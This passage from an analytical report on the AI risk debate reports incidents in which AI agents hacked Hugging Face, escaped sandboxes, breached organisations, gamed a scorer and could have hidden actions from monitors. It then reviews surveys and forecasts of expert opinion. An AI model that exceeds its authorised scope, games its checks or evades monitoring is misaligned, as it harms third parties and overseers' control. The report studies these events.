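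The claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals is conceptual, and the attack does little more than illustrate it. The agents could tell that what they were doing was wrong, and most did it anyway.

The agreement for the investigation excluded two of the questions that matter most to this argument: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators' own report gives a formal start date of 26 June, but almost all their data came from the July week.

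### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

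Riemer and Peter's explanation fits these breaches better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face. If engineers tell a model to attack a practice target and accidentally connect it to a real one, the model can do serious damage while following its instructions. Such a case doesn't support any of the alarmists' premises about goals, but it counts against the hope that competent developers will keep dangerous systems contained, because Anthropic emphasizes safety more than most of its rivals and still made the mistake more than once.

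Alarmists can reply that a model capable enough to break into a real organisation ought to notice that it isn't a practice target, and stop. Whether a model noticed is therefore more informative than how many organisations it breached. A model that noticed and carried on would have the same problem as OpenAI's agents.

Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, draws the most alarming conclusion from the attack on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI's models autonomously hacked a tech startup*, Abbass (2026) writes that it is no longer a question of "if" agents will go rogue and attack people by themselves. But he also notes that Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model, from Z.AI, to diagnose and counter the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather strengthen defences than restrict models, could cite that in their favour.

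### The pauses and the shelved release

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models the company planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

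In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their own sandboxes, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so this pause lasted at most eleven days.

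OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Optimists can treat all this as evidence that companies find faults and stop work when they have to. A leading company stopped work twice in one summer at considerable cost, whereas Vinge thought competitors would do whatever it took to build a superintelligence first. For the systems of 2026, these events count against the claim that people would fail to stop a dangerous one.

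Pauses and cancelled releases would offer less protection against the more capable systems that alarmists have in mind. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape, and both were short. A company willing to pause for two weeks might not pause for two years, particularly if a rival kept going. Cancelling a release protects customers, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for customers. A company can also keep using a shelved model in its own research, where the model may have access to the code and computers used to build its successor.

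The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is also bad news about training. OpenAI had begun working harder to teach its models to stay within their permissions, but its next release candidate still didn't do so reliably. This doesn't show that the new methods fail, because Astra may have completed most of its training before they were ready.

Later findings are similarly mixed. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number is alarming, but it comes from a deliberate search of old records, and a company that didn't look would have reported nothing. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected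 its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

AI could contribute to a catastrophe without going rogue if it lets far more people make biological weapons, as Joy feared. The best test so far is reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

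The difference was not significant, and AI clearly didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the share who finished, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers estimated from the combined results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

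Suppose, as before, that each person able to make a deadly plague has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. If AI increases the number of such people from 1,000 to 1,400, the yearly chance of an attempt rises from 0.1 to 0.14 percent. If it increases the number to 100,000, the chance rises to almost 10 percent. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 came nowhere near causing the larger increase. It can't rule out a modest effect from those models, or a large one from the much more capable models of 2026.

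It also doesn't show whether AI helps a trained biologist, who has already mastered the manual work that most of the beginners failed at. Such a person might lack only good advice on what to make.

### Can AI repair AI?

Optimists also hope that AI will speed up safety research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is direct evidence against the most pessimistic version of the premise about training, which is that developers can't repair bad behaviour at all. If the method works widely, safety research could grow as fast as the supply of AI.

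But someone has to discover a failure before a machine can mitigate it, and alarmists most fear the failures that nobody has noticed. Mitigation can also reduce a failure without removing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put enormous effort into satisfying a scorer instead of doing the task. An automated researcher rewarded for lowering a measure of bad behaviour could similarly learn to lower the measure without reducing the behaviour.

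The investigation of the attack also tested automated safety work. The agents had produced far more text than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computation to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. They could not have done the inquiry without the model, but it made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the one they used had misled them.

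AI seems more dependable when people can check what it finds. While testing OpenAI's sandboxes, the company's agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. Software flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but an AI's claim that another AI has good goals is much harder to check.

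### What to watch for

Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, says companies should know what evidence would show autonomy increasing faster than their controls. A raw count of incidents is poor evidence of this because it rises with use and with how hard people look. If the rate of serious incidents per hour of agent work halves in a year while agents do eight times as much work, the total still quadruples. The rate is more useful, provided that companies monitor each new model in the same way. A rate that fell over several generations of models would favour the optimists, and one that rose with capability would favour the alarmists.

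Companies can test Riemer and Peter's explanation. If security was the main problem, agents with sound sandboxes and a permitted way to give up on an impossible task should almost never try to break out. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. If the models still probe for a way out, better security will not be enough.

The target of any deception matters too. In July the agents tried to fool a scorer and left their reasoning visible. Finding models that wrote innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else, or that disabled monitoring to avoid correction by people, would be a much worse sign. Several years of more capable models without such a case would be reassuring, as long as outsiders had enough access to find one.

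The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more demanding test. METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. A company could also predict how much a change in training will reduce unauthorised behaviour in its next model, and let outsiders measure the result. Accurate predictions for model after model would show that developers understand how training affects behaviour, while repeated errors would support the alarmists even if nobody got hurt.

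The obvious next step in studying the risk of biological weapons is to repeat the novice trial with current models and more participants. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

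## Who belongs to which camp, and why people change sides

The incidents of 2026 convinced some people that AI was dangerous and others only that OpenAI was careless, so something besides the evidence must affect which camp people join. Surveys show roughly how many people hold each view, and in a few studies researchers have tried to explain why people hold the views they do.

### What AI researchers expect

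AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median answer was 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. About half of the researchers gave at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave at least 25 percent.

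The median had doubled from 5 percent a year earlier, but this overstates how much researchers' fear grew. The average, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives as 16.2 percent for 2023, rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a few people in the middle change their minds.

Many researchers are hopeful and afraid at the same time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68 percent of researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In this report's terms they are optimists, but they could have signed the 2023 statement on extinction without contradicting themselves.

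Researchers also disagree about speed. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. They are less divided on safety research, with 72 percent wanting more of it.

Their most common worries are about misuse. Portfolio reports that 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 people, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because people can be seriously concerned about a risk and still worry more about something else.

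Whether researchers look like gradualists depends on what they are asked. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2042. It asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the equivalent date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should be close together. Because they are so far apart, gradualists and believers in a rupture could each cite the survey as evidence that researchers agree with them.

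The survey also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A newer survey by the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent expected good long-term effects and 29 percent bad ones, while almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about ten points by chance alone.

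### The intelligence explosion in 2016

In its first survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about the intelligence explosion argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 percent of the researchers thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about even odds, and 50 percent thought it unlikely. The whole survey had 352 respondents, 21 percent of those invited.

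The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of AI surpassing people at every task, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty. Most expected this acceleration eventually but doubted it would be sudden. They answered before ChatGPT and before AI could do useful research, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

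### Who answers surveys

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10 percent replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

Worried people might also be more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that its invitations don't mention risk and that it pays people to take part. In 2023 it looked separately at respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of very intelligent machines. Their median was also 5 percent, so the result didn't come from enthusiasts for the subject.

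This check doesn't help with people who don't reply because they find the subject silly. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that they might be a tenth of those who don't reply. Suppose that 10 of every 100 invited researchers reply, and that 9 of the other 90 find the subject silly and would have answered zero. If everyone else resembles the people who replied, the true median is the 45th percentile of the published answers. Since 49 percent of respondents gave less than a 10 percent chance, the median would fall below 10 percent but still be far from zero.

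Selection can have a much bigger effect when people attend an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50 percent on average. That is about three times the average among researchers in 2023.

The definition of a catastrophe matters as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks. They rated 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years if nothing changes. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. If the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10 percent likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe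 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. Either the experts think such a loss is very likely, or they think the risks overlap a great deal, or they judged each risk without considering the combined probability.

### Forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveys a panel of AI experts every month and compares their answers with the public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

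In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares the panel's answers to two other questions and adds results from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey.

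| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| What share of American working hours will involve generative AI in 2030? | 18% | – | 10% |
| Will AI's effect on the United States be positive over 20 years? (share saying yes) | 56% | – | 17% |

The public therefore expects less from AI than experts do, but also expects it to turn out worse. This comes close to the empty cell in the grid of views, where people expect grave danger without a rupture. However, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, which would be a rupture. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat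 helpful.

People may not try to keep their answers consistent from one poll to another, and "somewhat likely" could mean anything from 10 to 60 percent. The YouGov result shows that the fear is widespread, but it can't be compared with the researchers' median of 10 percent.

Experts also disagree a great deal with each other. In 2025, a quarter of the panel gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

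Some of the panel's results are also easy to misread. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected this wording after criticism. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. An expert who was certain of slow progress could still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

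### Does knowledge explain the split?

If people disagreed mainly because some hadn't heard the arguments, teaching them the arguments would reduce the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this on 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 10 percent of those he emailed replied.

Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool usually thought that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable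 than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't know the term.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, but his figures support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are exaggerated was −0.23, which means that knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample were professional safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study, and they could produce much of the correlation on their own.

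He also ran an experiment in which each person read one of four texts, including an extract from Joy's essay of 2000, an argument by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions significantly. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect, but a few minutes of reading clearly didn't change large numbers of minds.

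Despite these differences, 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people who think the danger is exaggerated evidently still want somebody to work on it.

### What the two sides actually disagree about

People in the debate often suspect their opponents of having different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many leading AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and compare each optimist with each pessimist. They then counted the basic disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests agreed on everything else.

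| Subject | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| AI companions | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The rest are disagreements about definitions. The row on companions rests on only 65 arguments, so its high figure for values could be chance.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the first row. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether people can recover from mistakes. LeCun expects AI to improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems will protect us from bad ones. Yampolskiy, who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy us, expects systems that rewrite themselves and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

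Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which is good evidence that the models represented the guests' arguments accurately. Sorting disagreements into causes and facts takes more judgement, though. Podcast guests also choose arguments they think will persuade an audience, and their private reasons may be different.

The result also applies mainly to the size of the risk. Two people who agree about how much a delay would reduce the danger can still disagree about whether to delay, for example because one of them is old and ill. This disagreement is about values and would appear only if they discussed what to do.

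### Eight weeks of debate

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long discussion would bring people's views on AI risk closer together. The 22 participants comprised a concerned group of experts on AI and its risks and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters. They spent eight weeks discussing each other's arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

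At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had changed its estimate much, even though they had come to understand each other's arguments reasonably well.

A gap that wide can come from fairly ordinary differences of judgement. If extinction requires four steps, someone who gives each step a 67 percent chance puts the overall risk at about 20 percent (0.67^4 ≈ 0.20), while someone who gives each step a 19 percent chance puts it at about 0.13 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of three and a half for each step and by a factor of more than 150 for the overall risk.

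The two groups expected much the same in the next few years. One of the most promising questions for narrowing the 20-point gap between them was whether independent testers would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about one point of it. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics put the risk at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40. Many sceptics thought AI could go terribly wrong but expected it to take far longer.

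This suggests that general expectations about how fast the world changes matter more than knowledge of AI. Superforecasters learn to start from how often similar things have happened, and by that standard extinction looks very unlikely. The concerned group thought that AI was too different from earlier technologies for this method to work. In the institute's 2026 panel, however, superforecasters expect AI to master long software tasks two years sooner than experts do, so people can evidently expect rapid progress and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

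The evidence on temperament is much thinner, because none of these studies was designed to measure it. But Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists use a similar mix of premises when they discuss the same subject, which is some evidence against the idea that the two sides think in fundamentally different ways. Pessimists give slightly more premises, perhaps because they feel a greater need to justify themselves.

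### People the maps leave out

A common map of the AI debate has three groups: "boomers" who welcome AI, "doomers" who fear extinction, and advocates of responsible development who care more about present harms. The guide Texas Public Radio published in September 2026 divides the debate more finely, separating effective accelerationists from the tech right and treating the AI ethics camp as its own faction. But the typical researcher is hard to place on any map that assigns each person to one faction, because they expect AI to do good and also give disaster a 10 percent chance.

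Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doesn't fit the usual labels either. She used to work on safety at OpenAI and criticises AI companies' security, but she doesn't believe the predictions of extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and compares the predictions to religious arguments. The same article quotes Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, on how many steps have to go right before anyone can build a working pathogen.

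Khlaaf's demand is reasonable, although nobody can directly test a prediction of extinction. Alarmists can meet the demand only by making predictions about earlier events, such as whether more capable agents try to escape more often.

Accounts of these factions also tend to leave out the public, by far the largest group. Politicians may care more about voters who like their current chatbot but fear its successors than about any of the named factions.

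### How Altman, Musk and others moved

Sam Altman has changed his mind about regulation more than about AI. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and later that year he helped found OpenAI. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. He also signed the statement on extinction, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

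After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman became more cautious again. He told staff in September 2026 that he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules that month. Altman expected AI to transform the world throughout these years, so he remained a believer in a rupture, but he changed how much he wanted governments to interfere.

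Elon Musk's stated beliefs have changed even less, though his conduct has changed a great deal. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause and registered the company that became xAI. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause wasn't realistic, so he would build it himself. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

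Musk's reasoning makes sense for one person but produces a race if everyone follows it. Each company can fear the technology and still develop it as fast as possible, because stopping alone would seem to leave the danger in place. So we can't infer what people believe from what they build. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks companies exaggerate the race problem and could stop without waiting for their rivals, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

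Yudkowsky changed his beliefs more than either of them. In 2000 he founded an institute to bring about superintelligence sooner, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had rejected that assumption, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and become an alarmist. He still expected an equally large change, but a philosophical argument had changed his view of whether it would be good.

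Others have changed their minds mainly about timing. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, had been worried for years, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. By September 2026 he thought there was less time, and wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

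### Money on every side

Investors in AI gain if governments leave it alone, and some of them spend heavily on politics. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants one light set of national rules for AI in place of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

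Companies that ask for regulation may benefit from it. An audit that costs $10 million a year hardly matters to a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a competitor that brings in $20 million. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

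The largest funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose grantees include AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he has supported the study of AI's dangers while standing to profit from its success.

AI Impacts says it has no reason to please its funders, because money for such surveys has been easy to find. It also points out that it spends much of the money paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the suspicion that someone distorts the results. But funders can also influence a field without distorting results, by paying people who already think the question is important. A survey of AI researchers by a group that considered the idea of extinction absurd might ask very different questions.

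Polls by campaigners also need careful reading. According to NDTV, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 83 percent of Americans want to regulate AI or slow it down. That figure combines people who want product labels with people who want to stop AI training.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

A motive can explain why someone makes a claim, but the claim may still be true. A fire-alarm salesman profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. To refute Andreessen's case for acceleration or Yudkowsky's case for stopping, a critic has to find a false premise or a bad inference.

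Motives matter when we rely on someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and the head of an AI company warns that it is. You estimate a 60 percent chance that he would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 40 percent chance if it weren't, because warnings also bring publicity. The odds of danger then rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or from 10 percent to about 14. If his motive would lead him to give the warning equally often whether or not the danger were real, the warning is not evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10 percent rather than fall to zero.

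People's statements carry more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Giving up his job is good evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people are often mistaken.

The position of safety researchers inside the companies is harder to judge. Palisade Research interviewed 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had published 12 of the interviews by early October. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that the people who agreed to talk were mostly those with something to say.

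Readers can check an argument without deciding whom to trust. The break-even formula for a delay gives the same result whether an investor or an alarmist uses it. But neither can calculate how much a delay would reduce the risk, and when they offer an estimate instead, readers have reason to ask what they stand to gain.
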